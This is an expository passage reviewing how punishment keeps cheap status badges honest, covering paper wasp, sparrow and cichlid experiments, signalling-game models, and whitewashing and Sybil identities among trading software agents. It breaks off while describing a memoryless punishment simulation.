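# Status badges kept honest by punishment, and what happens when identities are cheap

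## Cheap badges, punishment and disposable identities

A badge of status is a mark or label that indicates its bearer's fighting ability, rank or standing and takes almost no resources to display. Paper wasps are the standard example. Females of the species *Polistes dominulus* have black spots on the face. Those with more broken-up patterns fight better, and rivals avoid them, according to *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps*. Black pigment takes few resources to make, so a weak wasp could in principle have a strong wasp's markings and be avoided too. But wasps punish individuals whose markings prove false, as *Rank crime and punishment* (2004) recounts, and this appears to limit cheating.

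People constantly use badges of this kind, and more recently software agents that buy and sell services for their owners have used them too. Unlike with a wasp, whoever runs a software agent can shut it down and restart it under a new name, so that others take it for a stranger. Any punishment that depends on recognising the offender then affects only the abandoned name.

### Why a free badge invites cheating

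Biologists call a signal conventional when it is easy to produce and its link to what it stands for is arbitrary. Black spots, for example, do not make a wasp strong. *Signals, cues and meaning* (Donath, 2011) gives a human example, a full racing outfit, which a novice cyclist can buy as easily as a champion can. A badge's bearer is the individual, account or agent that displays it, and a receiver is anyone who reads the badge and acts on it.

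Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, imagine a mutant that displays a high-status badge without the strength to match. If other animals don't punish the bluff, the mutant wins some contests that an honest animal of the same strength would lose, and it suffers no extra harm, so bluffers spread. As false badges become more common, animals that defer to the badge give up food to bluffers more often, until they do better to ignore it. Strong animals then lose the benefit of the badge too.

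Receivers could avoid all this by relying on better evidence, but getting it takes more effort from them as well as from the signaller. Dawkins and Guilford give the example of roaring in red deer stags. A challenger can learn how fast a harem holder is able to roar only by roaring at his own full rate, which may exhaust both stags. When little is at stake, a receiver does better to glance at a marking that takes little effort to produce. Dawkins and Guilford cite a fitting observation that birds are more likely to respect status badges where food is scattered than where it lies in clumps worth fighting over.

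The effort and risk of checking also limit how much cheating receivers will root out. In *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community*, an essay on the Usenet discussion groups of the 1990s, Donath imagines testing a man in a "Powerlifter" T-shirt by challenging him to a fight. If he is weaker than the shirt suggests, he loses and will probably stop wearing it, but if he really is that strong, the challenger gets hurt. Such tests are more worthwhile when cheats are common, so a low level of cheating can survive indefinitely. The badge remains useful as long as it is accurate often enough for receivers to keep acting on it.

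Some signals stay honest because they burden fakers more than honest senders, as a heavy rack of antlers burdens a weak moose more than a strong one. Others are physically impossible to fake. A small tiger, for example, cannot leave claw marks as high up a tree as a large one. Neither safeguard protects a mark that anyone can easily display. Donath describes punishment as the primary means of keeping such conventional signals honest.

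### Immediate and deferred sanctions

A sanction is a loss that receivers impose on a bearer whose badge proves false. It deters cheating only if the expected loss exceeds the gain from the false badge. The sanction must also reach the cheat, and what that requires depends on when the loss occurs.

An immediate sanction happens during the encounter, when the bearer is bitten, chased off or made to forfeit a deposit it put down beforehand. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* describes a case in a cooperative fish with a horizontal stripe on its face. Fish whose stripes the researchers had darkened received 2.6 times as much aggression as untampered controls, and were attacked sooner. Fish with artificially paled stripes received about 1.5 times as much aggression as controls, so the other fish were not reacting only to exaggeration. Immediate punishment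 doesn't require anyone to remember the offender. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* makes the same point with a model whose agents have no memory of past behaviour and punish those who deceive them. Signalling in the model becomes reliable if the punishment is harsh enough.

A deferred sanction takes effect in later encounters. For example, a cheated buyer refuses to deal with the seller again, or warns other buyers, who then stay away. *Notes on signaling theory*, a 2005 draft, describes the conditions for each kind of punishment. For the victim to punish later, the victim must recognise the offender. For a whole community to punish, the victim must also be able to tell others who the offender was, and they must care enough to act. The draft concludes that if nobody can identify the signaller, any punishment has to be immediate.

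People rely heavily on deferred sanctions because so many frauds are discovered late. A patient discovers bad advice weeks after taking it, and a company may find errors in purchased data only when a product fails. An immediate sanction can still work in such cases if the encounter is kept open, for example by a deposit that the seller gets back only after the buyer has had time to check. Without such an arrangement, punishment depends on being able to find the same party again.

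### What a body supplies for nothing

Animals rarely have trouble finding the same individual again. Donath states the rule for the physical world as "one body, one identity", which covers three separate things that punishment relies on.

An animal's body carries one badge at a time. A wasp, for example, shows the same face to every rival it meets. It also cannot appear as ten wasps to outnumber an opponent or back up its own claim, so receivers that count individuals get the right number.

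A wasp that comes out of a fight injured or short of energy takes that condition into its next fight. It is weaker even if its next opponent does not recognise it or know about the earlier fight.

An animal also cannot exchange its body for an unmarked one. It may be able to escape its bad reputation among its old neighbours by moving to a place where no one has seen it lose, but it has to make the journey, and it arrives with the same face and wounds.

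Donath reports that some claim a person can have as many online personas as they have time and energy to create. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, contrast changing one's identity in ordinary life, which may involve national governments and cosmetic surgery, with changing it on the internet, which may take a few keystrokes. Some newer systems don't even require a registration form. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes identities as "essentially free" where each is just a public key, a long number that any computer can generate.

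### Whitewashing and the Sybil attack

When identities are easy to replace, there are two ways around punishment. One is whitewashing, which means dropping a punished identity and returning under a new one. It appeared early on Usenet, where readers could put a tiresome writer's name in a "killfile", a filter that hid everything posted under that name. This was a purely deferred sanction, and some writers responded by changing names continually. Donath quotes a reader who gave up when the filter file passed ten kilobytes, about half of it one man's aliases.

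The manoeuvre works because others cannot tell a returning offender from a genuine newcomer. Friedman and Resnick assume this in their model, and they also describe how it affected real groups. People who faked serious illnesses on health support forums often reappeared under another name after members found them out. One group of about 400 members, mostly parents of premature babies, discovered that a supposed 15-year-old had deceived them for months. The impostor could leave without penalty, but the group began asking people to prove that they really were such parents, and the suspicion put off some honest newcomers.

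In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities at once to gain influence or to vouch for itself. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* analyses the problem in peer-to-peer systems, which are networks of computers with no central operator. These systems often use redundancy to protect themselves against faulty machines, but redundancy fails if one party can pose as a substantial share of the machines. The paper shows that, without a central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

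Whitewashing escapes a past penalty, whereas a Sybil attack multiplies present influence, and even a party with a spotless record can carry one out. The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), for instance, describes a Sybil attacker as creating many identities to "amplify influence or evade punishment". The difference matters when designing a remedy. If a forum lets each member hold only one name at a time but replace it whenever they like, nobody can stuff a ballot, but anyone can abandon a bad record. Limiting each party to one name permanently prevents both. A party that already holds a hundred names can switch to another when one is penalized, so a system that allows Sybil attacks usually allows whitewashing as well.

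### A reliable supplier, restarted

Software agents already trade with one another in markets. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66 million agent transactions over 157 days on 16 blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. The transactions totalled $6.1 million, an average of roughly nine cents each. No buyer will go to court over a bad purchase that small, so most of the discipline on sellers has to come from inside the market.

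*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes current AI agents as having three parts: a large language model, a "harness" that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back, and a "scaffold" of extra software such as tools and memory. All of this can be stored in files. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

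Suppose a principal sets up such an agent to sell cleaned-up data and enters it in a marketplace that anybody can join without approval. The principal generates a key, which the market lists as Agent 41, and adds the words "reliable supplier" to the profile. The label is free and nobody checks it, so it is a conventional signal, a badge in the same sense as the wasp's face.

A buyer reads the tag and pays in advance. Agent 41 delivers a junk file and keeps the money. The next day the buyer finds out and leaves a bad review, the market marks Agent 41 down, and other buyers start to avoid it. So far the system has worked, because receivers have detected a false badge and imposed a deferred sanction.

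The principal then stops the program, generates a new key and restarts the agent from the same files. The agent has the same model, tools and instructions, including whatever led it to send junk. The market lists it as Agent 87, a newcomer with no history, and its profile carries the words "reliable supplier". The bad review is still public, but it is attached to Agent 41.

The principal's loss depends on the reputation Agent 41 had built up. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice and separates how good a reputation is from how long a track record supports it, because buyers trust a high score more when it rests on many past jobs. An agent with two years of satisfied customers loses a stream of future orders when it abandons its name, while a week-old agent loses almost nothing. The full restart cost, meaning everything a party loses or pays when it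 replaces one identity with another, can therefore be high even where a new name is free.

The free tag makes the lost record less of a setback. If buyers act on the words "reliable supplier" alone, Agent 87 can take advance payments from its first hour. Buyers who have learned to ignore the tag and insist on a long history are protected against Agent 87, but the badge is then useless to them, and an honest newcomer with the same tag must also build a long history before these buyers will deal with it.

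The principal could also have skipped the restart and run a hundred copies at once, each buying cheap items from the others and leaving glowing reviews. That would be a Sybil attack, which requires no earlier offence. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that AI agents have no biological substrate to tie an identity to and that an operator can duplicate their capabilities at close to zero marginal cost. Gatta and colleagues likewise treat replacing an agent after misconduct and running many at once as separate problems with a common source, the lack of a lasting link between the identities buyers see and an accountable principal.

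When Agent 41 became Agent 87, the files and the principal stayed the same, and the principal still had the buyer's money. The market had attached its penalty to the name, the one thing the principal could discard without losing anything. More conventional platforms attach penalties elsewhere, for example by verifying a seller's bank details or business registration, so that a suspended seller cannot easily return. An open marketplace gives up those checks so that anybody can join.

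We need to ask what must persist from one encounter to the next for punishment to keep a badge honest when the badge takes no effort to produce. A wasp's body provides this continuity naturally. We need evidence to tell whether registration fees, deposits or an established member's word can provide it artificially, and how much they would burden honest newcomers. We can start with experiments in which researchers deliberately falsified animals' badges.

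## Experiments with altered badges in wasps and birds

To test whether animals punish a false badge, researchers usually paint or dye an animal so that it looks stronger or weaker than it is, put it with a rival and count the attacks. They also need a sham control, a group of animals that get the same paint with no change in appearance, because the smell of the paint or the stress of handling might provoke a rival.

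### Painted faces

Tibbetts and Dale (2004), in *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, first described the badge in female *Polistes dominulus* (now usually called *Polistes dominula*). In spring, queens start new nests alone or in small groups. Each group's dominant queen produces the vast majority of the offspring, so a queen has a lot to gain by intimidating her rivals.

Researchers use a score called brokenness to measure how broken up a wasp's black facial markings are. *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* describes the procedure. Researchers reduce a photograph of the central part of the face to a grid of 30 by 60 pixels, count the black pixels in each column, and take the standard deviation of the counts. A plain yellow face scores zero, and so would a perfectly even black bar, because every column would have the same number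 of black pixels. Separate spots and wavy edges raise the score by making the columns differ.

Tibbetts and Dale reported that facial patterns strongly predicted both body size and dominance, but the link with size was weak. Green, Leadbeater and colleagues (2013), in *Clypeal patterning in the paper wasp Polistes dominulus*, point out that brokenness accounted for less than 3% of the variation in size in the 2004 data (r² = 0.028), and that later work found no such correlation in a second American population. If the face is informative, it must mostly signal something other than size, such as how hard a wasp fights.

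Tibbetts and Dale then staged contests between pairs of wasps that had never met. Milius reports in *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots* that Tibbetts used model-aeroplane paint to make some faces more broken and others less so, and painted sham controls in a way that preserved their natural spots. Losing wasps with altered faces received considerably more aggression from the winner than losing sham controls did. Fights involving an altered wasp also lasted unusually long. Scientific American reported that rivals harassed altered wasps more, whether they were painted to look weak or strong.

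Joan Strassmann, a biologist who commented on the work for Milius, called the earlier evidence for social punishment "equivocal". The experiment with painted wasps provided clearly better evidence, but it did not show how rivals detected the cheats. A rival had never seen the altered wasp before, so it could not have known what the wasp's face used to look like. The researchers suspected that something in the cheat's behaviour or smell gave it away.

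### Separating the face from the fighter

In *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, Tibbetts and Izzo (2010) tested the behavioural explanation. They reasoned that a rival might notice when a wasp with a face that signals strength fights like a weak one, so they altered the face and the behaviour independently.

Tibbetts and Izzo collected queens around Ann Arbor, Michigan, just after the wasps had emerged from winter dormancy. They painted some faces to signal strength in the top quarter of the population and gave other wasps sham paint. To change behaviour, they gave some wasps six doses of methoprene over two weeks, while controls got only the solvent. Methoprene mimics juvenile hormone, which is linked to dominance and fertility in these wasps. In the pair's earlier work, wasps treated this way had dominated their rivals in 70% of trials.

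Each treated wasp then spent two hours with an untreated stranger of almost exactly the same weight, from a site at least five kilometres from its own. An observer who did not know the treatments scored the videotapes for mounts, bites and grapples. The experiment had 81 trials, with about 20 pairs in each of four groups.

| Face | Hormone treatment | Relation of face to behaviour | Aggression received | Rank |
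|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | No | Match | Low | Usually settled |
| Made stronger | No | Face overstates | Higher than in every other group | More reversals |
| Unchanged | Yes | Face understates | Low | More often unsettled |
| Made stronger | Yes | Match | Low | Usually settled |

The wasps in the last row had the same sort of false face as the bluffers, yet drew no more attacks than the controls. This makes it unlikely that the paint itself provoked the attacks, or that wasps simply attack any wasp that looks strong. A false badge drew extra attacks only when the wasp didn't fight as strongly as its badge indicated.

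In the opposite mismatch, a hormone-treated wasp with an ordinary face did not receive extra aggression, but its contests more often ended with neither wasp submitting. Rivals apparently would not defer to a wasp that looked weak, and the wasp would not give way either. This doesn't quite agree with the 2004 experiment, in which wasps painted to look weaker were also harassed more. But in 2004 the researchers reduced the markings on a normal wasp, while in 2010 they left the face alone and made the wasp more dominant, which may have made it a less inviting target.

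The evidence for extra aggression is moderate. If the treatments had no effect, differences at least this large among the four groups would occur about 1.3% of the time. For the comparison between bluffers and wasps that received both treatments, the figure was 3.5%, without correction for multiple comparisons. A larger replication by another laboratory would be very useful, especially since Tibbetts took part in both experiments.

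### What the bluffer takes away from the fight

A few extra bites would do little to deter bluffing if the wasp recovered at once. In *Socially selected ornaments influence hormone titers of signalers and receivers*, Tibbetts, Crocker and Huang (2016) looked for an effect on the body. They again paired painted bluffers with unaltered rivals of similar size. The bouts lasted two hours in a small Plexiglas box, and the researchers then took blood from the wasps to measure their juvenile hormone, according to *Dishonesty is aggressively punished in the world of paper wasps* (2016), a University of Michigan news release.

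Bluffers again received more aggression than controls, and this lowered their juvenile hormone below the level in controls immediately after the contest. By contrast, wasps that had faced a strong-looking opponent had higher levels three hours after a contest than wasps that had faced a weak-looking one. Tibbetts said she had not expected cheating to alter the rival's physiology as well.

Juvenile hormone influences a queen's rank and reproduction, so a bluffer that comes out of a fight with less of it, at the time of year when queens compete for nests, may do worse afterwards. Tibbetts and colleagues say only that the drop "may have long-term costs". They measured hormones over hours and did not follow the bluffers to see whether they lost nests or laid fewer eggs. The hormone's half-life is only about an hour and a half, according to the 2010 paper, so any lasting harm would have to come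 from the temporary drop's effect on the wasp's behaviour or development.

### Dyed sparrows and a fish facing a mirror

The idea that a mismatch exposes a cheat is older than the wasp experiments. In the 1970s the ornithologist Sievert Rohwer ran a similar experiment on Harris's sparrows, which spend the winter in flocks of mixed ages. The darkness of their heads and throat patches, or "bibs", varies a lot from bird to bird. He dyed pale first-year birds to look like adults. According to Stanford University's *Bird Badges*, undyed first-year birds initially avoided the dyed ones, and the dyed birds then began to actively dominate them.

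The bluff thus worked against birds of similar rank, but much less well against high-ranking birds. When Rohwer dyed subordinates to look like dominants, many failed to rise in status because the established dominants kept challenging and persecuting them. Subordinates that received testosterone as well as dye did rise. Tibbetts and Izzo later found the same pattern in wasps, where a false badge succeeded once the animal also behaved like a dominant.

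The sparrow experiments are harder to interpret, however. In a flock, a dominant bird that attacks a newly dyed subordinate may simply remember who it is. Tibbetts and Izzo, who note that critics objected to the methods, altered their own wasps before any meeting so that familiarity could not affect the result. Senar (1999), in *Plumage colouration as a signal of social status*, adds that if a dyed bird enters a flock and fails to beat the dominants, the result is ambiguous. It could mean that dark plumage is not a signal, but it could just as well mean that it is a signal and the birds have ways of catching cheats.

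Experiments on other birds give mixed results, and evidently not every species with a badge punishes bluffers. Dyed subordinate dark-eyed juncos met the same sort of persecution as the Harris's sparrows. In white-crowned sparrows, bluffers don't seem to attract extra aggression from dominant adult males in winter flocks, so a successful bluff may carry no penalty. Tibbetts and Izzo also cite experiments on siskins and red-shouldered widowbirds in which altered animals may gain status without being challenged.

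Among fish, the clearest case is the Princess of Burundi cichlid, whose facial stripe was described in the previous section. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* describes an experiment in which each fish faced a mirror instead of another fish, and reacted to its reflection as an intruder would to a territory owner of the same size. The researchers tested every fish twice, with two of three treatments: a darkened stripe, a paled stripe or a sham. Because the reflection is always as large and as strong as the fish itself, differences in aggression cannot come from one fish being the better fighter.

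The altered stripes were darker or paler than any on the untreated fish, so the fish may have been reacting partly to an odd-looking face. A reflection also cannot injure a fish, so the experiment measured how readily fish attack cheats, not how much harm cheats suffer. The stripe works differently from a wasp's spots, which stay the same after a defeat. It shows whether a cichlid currently means to fight, and the fish can change it within seconds, so a beaten fish can withdraw its threat. In 20 staged fights between real fish, the stripe's darkness at the start did not predict the winner, and losers had turned pale by the end.

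Tibbetts has compared the wasps' markings to karate belts and to the chest patches of house sparrows. The male sparrow's black bib was the textbook badge of status for decades. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2018) then pooled published and unpublished data on whether males with larger bibs rank higher. The average effect was small and uncertain, and they found signs that the published literature had overstated it. If bib size is a poor guide to rank, there is little honesty for punishment to explain. Selective publication could also have exaggerated the evidence for other badges, including those that only a few research groups have studied.

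### Wasps that ignore the badge

The paper wasp's badge does not work everywhere. Most of the evidence for it comes from New York and Michigan, where the species recently arrived from Europe. Researchers who looked for the same effects in European populations have mostly not found them.

Green and colleagues carried out the most thorough of these studies near Conil de la Frontera in southern Spain. They marked 3,133 founding queens over the 2008 season, photographed the faces of those with spots and used genetic tests to match offspring to their mothers. In 38 groups containing 252 queens, the average within-nest correlation between the brokenness of a queen's facial markings and her number of female pupae was 0.03, close to zero.

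They found no link between brokenness and rank either. Low-ranking queens spend more time away from the nest looking for food, so the researchers used time away as a rough measure of rank. Among 97 queens in 18 groups, the correlation between time away and brokenness was −0.03. Brokenness also didn't predict which of 118 queens survived a month of the founding season. Among queens with spots, smaller queens had more broken patterns, the opposite of what Tibbetts and Dale had reported.

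Green and colleagues acknowledge that their study might have missed a real effect. Only 13% to 26% of queens at the three sites had any spots, so there was little variation to study. Data on queens nesting alone were especially limited, since 47 of the 56 produced no pupae. The team could not add variation by painting on more spots, because its attempts to alter the faces of free-living wasps had failed.

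Other results support the same conclusion, however. In *Cues, concessions, and inheritance*, Zanette and Field (2009) tested whether facial colour patterns, body size, kinship or order of arrival explained rank on 53 nests. Green and colleagues report that the study found no physical or behavioural trait that determined rank in the Spanish population, although it did not look at brokenness specifically. Green and Field had also repeated an American experiment in which wasps choose whether to feed near dead wasps with differently painted faces. American wasps avoided the faces that signalled strength, but Spanish wasps did not. In central Italy, a laboratory study of colonies found no relationship between brokenness and either rank or survival.

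In their review *How does communication evolve?*, Sheehan and Jernigan (2024) conclude that the markings function as signals in North America but have no demonstrated signalling function in Spain. They call the Italian evidence mixed. Most Italian studies found no badge, but in one experiment, queens on their nests challenged dead wasps with the strongest-looking faces less than they challenged the others. The researchers had first removed the waxy chemicals that wasps use as scent, so the queens could judge the dead wasps only by their faces.

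Sheehan and Jernigan report that more than 80% of queens have spots in the American populations, compared with about 40% in Italy and about 20% in Spain. Where most faces are plain yellow, two rivals will usually look the same, so a wasp gains little by paying attention to spots. Climate may explain part of the difference. When researchers reared Spanish pupae at cooler temperatures, the adults' faces had much more black, in more broken patterns. But the extra black was unrelated to body size or other measures of quality, so the marks can evidently appear without signalling quality.

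Green and colleagues also criticised the American evidence. Experimenters had staged fights in boxes with nothing to fight over or presented wasps with dead rivals, and such tests cannot show whether a face that signals strength helps a wasp in the wild. They asked for a study of American wasps' success in nature, which Tibbetts (2015) provided in *Socially selected ornaments and fitness*. Wasps whose faces signalled greater fighting ability had larger nests, were more likely to survive harsh winters and reached higher rank. Heavier wasps also dominated lighter ones, but they did not have larger nests or survive better.

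The American badge therefore seems to be real, and the Spanish studies do not refute the painted contests. Green and colleagues did not stage fights with wasps painted to bluff, so their data can help show whether facial marks are informative, but not whether wasps punish false ones. Their results do show that knowing the mark and the species is not enough to tell whether the mark works as a badge. Punishment can keep a badge honest only in a population whose members already respond to it.

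### Why a wasp bothers to punish

Attacking a cheat takes energy and risks injury, and much of the benefit goes to other wasps, which will then meet fewer cheats. Natural selection does not favour animals that take on such burdens purely to benefit others, so any account of social punishment has to explain how the punisher benefits.

Tibbetts and Izzo argue that a wasp fights a bluffer to find out whether it can win, not to enforce honesty. When a stranger has a strong face but fights weakly, a wasp that trusts the face and submits accepts a lower rank than it could have had. By continuing to fight, it can discover the stranger's true ability and take the higher rank. The bluffer gets bitten more as a result, which has the same effect as deliberate punishment.

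This also explains why wasps have a badge even though they are prepared to test it. Checking is worthwhile only when enough is at stake, as Dawkins and Guilford argued for other animals. Tibbetts and Izzo argue that wasps act on the face, accurate or not, in brief encounters over something of little value, but test a rival by challenging it in longer encounters or over something valuable, such as a nest. The American feeding experiments fit this, since wasps kept away from strong-looking faces. A wasp with a false face would then win some easy meals but be challenged and found out when it tried to take a nest.

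The explanation is plausible, and it doesn't require wasps to have any notion of lying. But Tibbetts and Izzo admit that they could not observe what a wasp was assessing as it fought. The contests with painted wasps also don't test the part about valuable prizes, because they all lasted two hours and offered the winner no food or nest. For that part, Tibbetts and Izzo rely on other experiments in which the value of the resource affected whether wasps challenged a rival.

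If they are right, the punishment is limited because the rival stops once it has established its rank, when further fighting would bring it no benefit. The number of bites is not matched to what the bluffer could gain from its false face across all its encounters. A bluffer that mostly competes over things of little value might therefore gain more than it loses from an occasional beating. Finding out whether punishment deters cheating would require measuring both gains and losses in survival or offspring, but the contests with painted faces measured only attacks and hormones. The models in the next section make this comparison theoretically.

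### Punishment among strangers

The wasps in the 2004 and 2010 contests had never met their opponents. The rival knew nothing about the bluffer's earlier behavior and had no other wasps to warn afterwards. It noticed the mismatch and punished the bluffer by attacking it during the same fight.

The punishment depended on the bluffer keeping the same body, along with any injuries and hormone changes from the fight. *Polistes dominula* wasps also keep the same markings throughout adult life, so one with a naturally misleading face would risk another beating in its next contest.

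In some populations of a related species, *Polistes fuscatus*, faces vary so much that the wasps use them to recognize individuals. Sheehan and Jernigan describe an experiment in Ithaca, New York, in which Tibbetts painted the faces of wild wasps. Wasps whose appearance changed received more aggression, while those painted without a change in appearance did not. Later experiments found that these wasps have robust long-term memories of one another and can learn about a wasp by watching it interact with others. A *fuscatus* wasp could in principle respond to a particular rival based on a past defeat, or avoid a wasp it had only seen fight another.

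Researchers found no individual recognition in *fuscatus* populations in central Pennsylvania and southern Louisiana, where the wasps' faces are much more alike. Wasps there could not single out a cheat for later punishment unless they remembered one another by some other means, and the tests found no sign that they did.

The painted *fuscatus* wasps come closest in this literature to animals with a new identity. Their altered faces brought them more aggression, but they had no punishment to escape, and the researchers were testing recognition, not cheating. None of these experiments let a punished cheat return as somebody else. An experiment could do this by painting a wasp to make it a bluffer, letting a rival beat it, repainting it and putting it back with the same rival. A wasp of either species would still carry its injuries into the second fight, but a *fuscatus* rival might no longer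 know that the two had met.

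## Models of honesty enforced by punishment

To compare what a cheat gains with what it loses, theorists assign numbers to the value of the prize and the losses from each kind of fight, then work out which behaviour does best. A behaviour is an evolutionarily stable strategy if no alternative does better once almost every animal follows it. Honest display can be stable in this sense even though honest animals lose nothing by producing the badge, as long as liars lose enough.

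### Enquist's contest between weak and strong

Early theorists strongly doubted that animals fighting over the same prize could exchange honest signals. According to *When honesty and cheating pay off* (Számadó 2017), Magnus Enquist's 1985 model was the first in which signals that are free to produce stay honest during such conflicts.

In Enquist's game, two animals compete for something they cannot share. Each is either weak or strong, with equal probability, and knows its own strength but not its rival's. Each shows one of two badges, A or B, which take no effort to produce. After seeing the rival's badge, an animal can flee, attack at once, or wait and attack only if the rival stays. Strong animals always beat weak ones, and animals of equal strength each win half their fights.

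Under the honest strategy, strong animals show A and weak ones show B. A strong animal attacks a rival that also shows A, but gives a rival showing B a chance to leave. A weak animal gives way to a rival showing A and fights one showing B. The cheat is a weak animal that shows A. It waits for a rival showing B to leave, and tries to flee from a rival showing A.

Let V be the value of the prize, c the average cost of a fight between equals, and d the harm a weak animal suffers when a strong one attacks it. If all the other animals are honest, a weak animal can expect these payoffs:

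| Badge shown by the weak animal | Against a weak rival | Against a strong rival |
|---|---|---|
| B (honest) | V/2 − c | 0 |
| A (bluff) | V | −d |

A bluffer gains V/2 + c against a weak rival, because it takes the whole prize without a fight, and loses d against a strong rival. The two kinds of rival are equally common, so honesty is stable if d is greater than V/2 + c.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and a fight between equals does 2 units of harm to each, so the threshold is 7. If a strong animal's attack does 8 units of harm to a weak one, honest weak animals average 1.5 per contest and bluffers average 1. If the attack does only 6 units of harm, bluffers average 2 and honesty breaks down.

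The threshold also depends on the proportion of strong animals. If only one animal in five is strong, a bluffer meets four easy victims for every dangerous rival, which raises the threshold from 7 to 28.

The model assumes that a bluffer's loss comes from immediate punishment, so a strong rival must be able to hurt the bluffer before it gets away. If bluffers could always escape unharmed, d would be zero and every weak animal would do better to show A. Hurd (1997), in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, argues that this assumption is realistic for small prizes. When birds compete for a few seeds at a feeder, the harm from a single fast peck can outweigh the value of the seeds.

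### What happens when the badge has a price

Hurd wrote out Enquist's payoffs in full and looked for every strategy that could do better than honesty. Apart from bluffing, he found only two candidates. A "coward" always shows the weak badge and flees. A "Trojan" is a strong animal that shows the weak badge and then attacks. The Trojan gains nothing from its disguise, because it has to fight weak rivals that would have fled from its true badge.

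Hurd then made badge A harmful to display. In his model this made the badge less trustworthy as a sign of strength, contrary to the usual view that harm makes a badge more trustworthy because only strong animals would accept it. Once the harm exceeds half of what a strong animal suffers in beating a weak one, strong animals do better to show the harmless badge and fight. The only stable honest arrangement left is one in which weak animals display the harmful badge to show that they are weak. They accept more harm to avoid a fight than strong animals would, because they have more to lose in one.

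This odd arrangement is fragile. Hurd notes that if animals also had a third, cost-free signal, none would use the costly one. His result applies to contests in which both sides display at the same time and value the prize equally, so it is not a general argument against making badges costly. It does show that cost alone may not keep weak parties from using a badge, and that the effect of the cost depends on who gains most from being believed.

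### Stable honesty may still be hard to reach

A strategy that is stable once common may never become common. In *Tough guys don't dance*, Noble reports that Caryl criticised Enquist's method in 1987 and reached the opposite conclusion from the same model. Noble tried to settle the disagreement with a simulation in which small neural networks controlled pairs of animals. Each animal could see its rival move towards attack or retreat, but could not see the rival's strength.

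After 5,000 generations in Noble's simulation, animals that could see their rivals' movements were fighting about as often as animals that could not see their rivals at all. Noble concluded that no signalling had evolved. But his animals had no separate badge to display, only movements that were already part of attacking or fleeing, so the simulation is better evidence about threatening gestures than about spots on a face.

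Later simulations of Enquist's own game gave conflicting results. Szalai and Számadó found that both honest signalling and a stable mixture of honesty and bluffing evolved, but Hamblin and Hurd, and then Helgesen and colleagues, found neither. Számadó's 2017 paper traces much of the disagreement to the starting population. When he began with a random mixture of all 36 possible behaviours, most populations ended up without meaningful signals. When he began with eight behaviours that included honest signalling, honesty was among the most frequent outcomes. The values chosen for the prize and fighting costs mattered as much. With those Helgesen and colleagues had used, signalling rarely evolved from either starting point.

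Számadó argues that animals would not start from a random mixture, because signals usually develop from behaviour that already carries some information. People who introduce a badge deliberately can announce what it means, so for them the more important question is whether honesty will last.

In some of Számadó's model populations, honest animals and bluffers coexisted indefinitely. He suggests that song sparrows may be a real example. These birds often sing very quietly before attacking. The song takes almost no effort, but rivals retaliate against it. It generally predicts attacks reliably, though some less aggressive birds overuse it and some aggressive ones underuse it.

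### The cost of deviating

For years the best-known explanation of honest signals was Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, which holds that signals are reliable because they are costly to produce. The peacock's tail is the usual example. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) showed in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* that honest signals need not be costly to produce, even when signallers and receivers have conflicting interests.

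In their simplest example, each signaller has a true quality q and can advertise any level s. Advertising is harmless if s is no higher than q, and fatal if s is higher. Each signaller wants to appear as good as possible, so it advertises exactly its true quality. The threat of harm keeps signallers honest, even though none of them is actually harmed.

Real penalties are rarely so abrupt, but the principle also holds for smooth cost curves. A signaller stops exaggerating when a slightly bigger claim would add as much cost as benefit. This determines how steeply the cost must rise around the honest claim, but not how high it is there, because adding the same amount to the cost of every claim does not change which claim is best. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved this for a much wider class of models.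 They showed that the cost of an honest signal can be zero or even negative, meaning that the signal benefits its sender whatever the receiver does.

To study honesty, researchers therefore need to falsify a badge and measure what happens to its bearer, as the experiments with painted wasps and cichlids did. They learn little about honesty by measuring the resources that honest animals put into their badges.

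Lachmann and colleagues also predicted that signals will be free where receivers can easily check a claim, and costly where they cannot and interests conflict. A sparrow that doubts a rival's badge can find out at once by starting a fight, but a peahen cannot check a male's genetic quality until her offspring grow up, when it is too late to punish him. Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, offers possible exceptions, such as a gazelle that leaps high into the air on seeing a predator. The leap uses a lot of energy, even though it advertises something the predator could test by giving chase. Fraser acknowledges that biologists still dispute the details of such cases.

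If sparrows often misread badges, punishment will harm honest birds too, because they will get into fights even when every badge is accurate. According to Lachmann and colleagues, evolution should then favour badges that are easier to read.

Lachmann and colleagues add that penalties imposed by others may keep signals honest for longer than production costs do. Evolution favours animals that make the same signal with fewer resources, which can gradually remove the cost that kept it honest. A signaller cannot reduce a penalty imposed by others in this way, but one that can change its name can reduce the penalty if it falls in later encounters.

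### A simulation of punishment without memory

In Enquist's game, a sharp threshold determines whether signaling is honest. Clark and Kimbrough's *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* simulates a population over time and shows that punishment may remove liars slowly. The 3,000 agents belong to castes of low, middle and high aggression, which start with 50, 75 and 100 units of resources, respectively. At first, 85% of agents signal a caste other than their own.

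At each step the program pairs two agents at random. One of them sees the other's signal and decides whether to fight or to pay a small cost and flee. The agent of the higher caste wins, or the richer one if their castes are equal. Winners take a larger share from liars than from honest losers:

| Winner's caste | Share taken from an honest loser | Share taken from a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 50% |
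| Middle | 50% | 75% |
| High | 75% | 100% |

An agent that falls below a tenth of its starting resources dies, and the program replaces it with a new agent of the same caste. The new agent copies the signalling habit of the richer of two randomly chosen members of that caste. Successful habits spread this way, although no agent remembers whom it has met.

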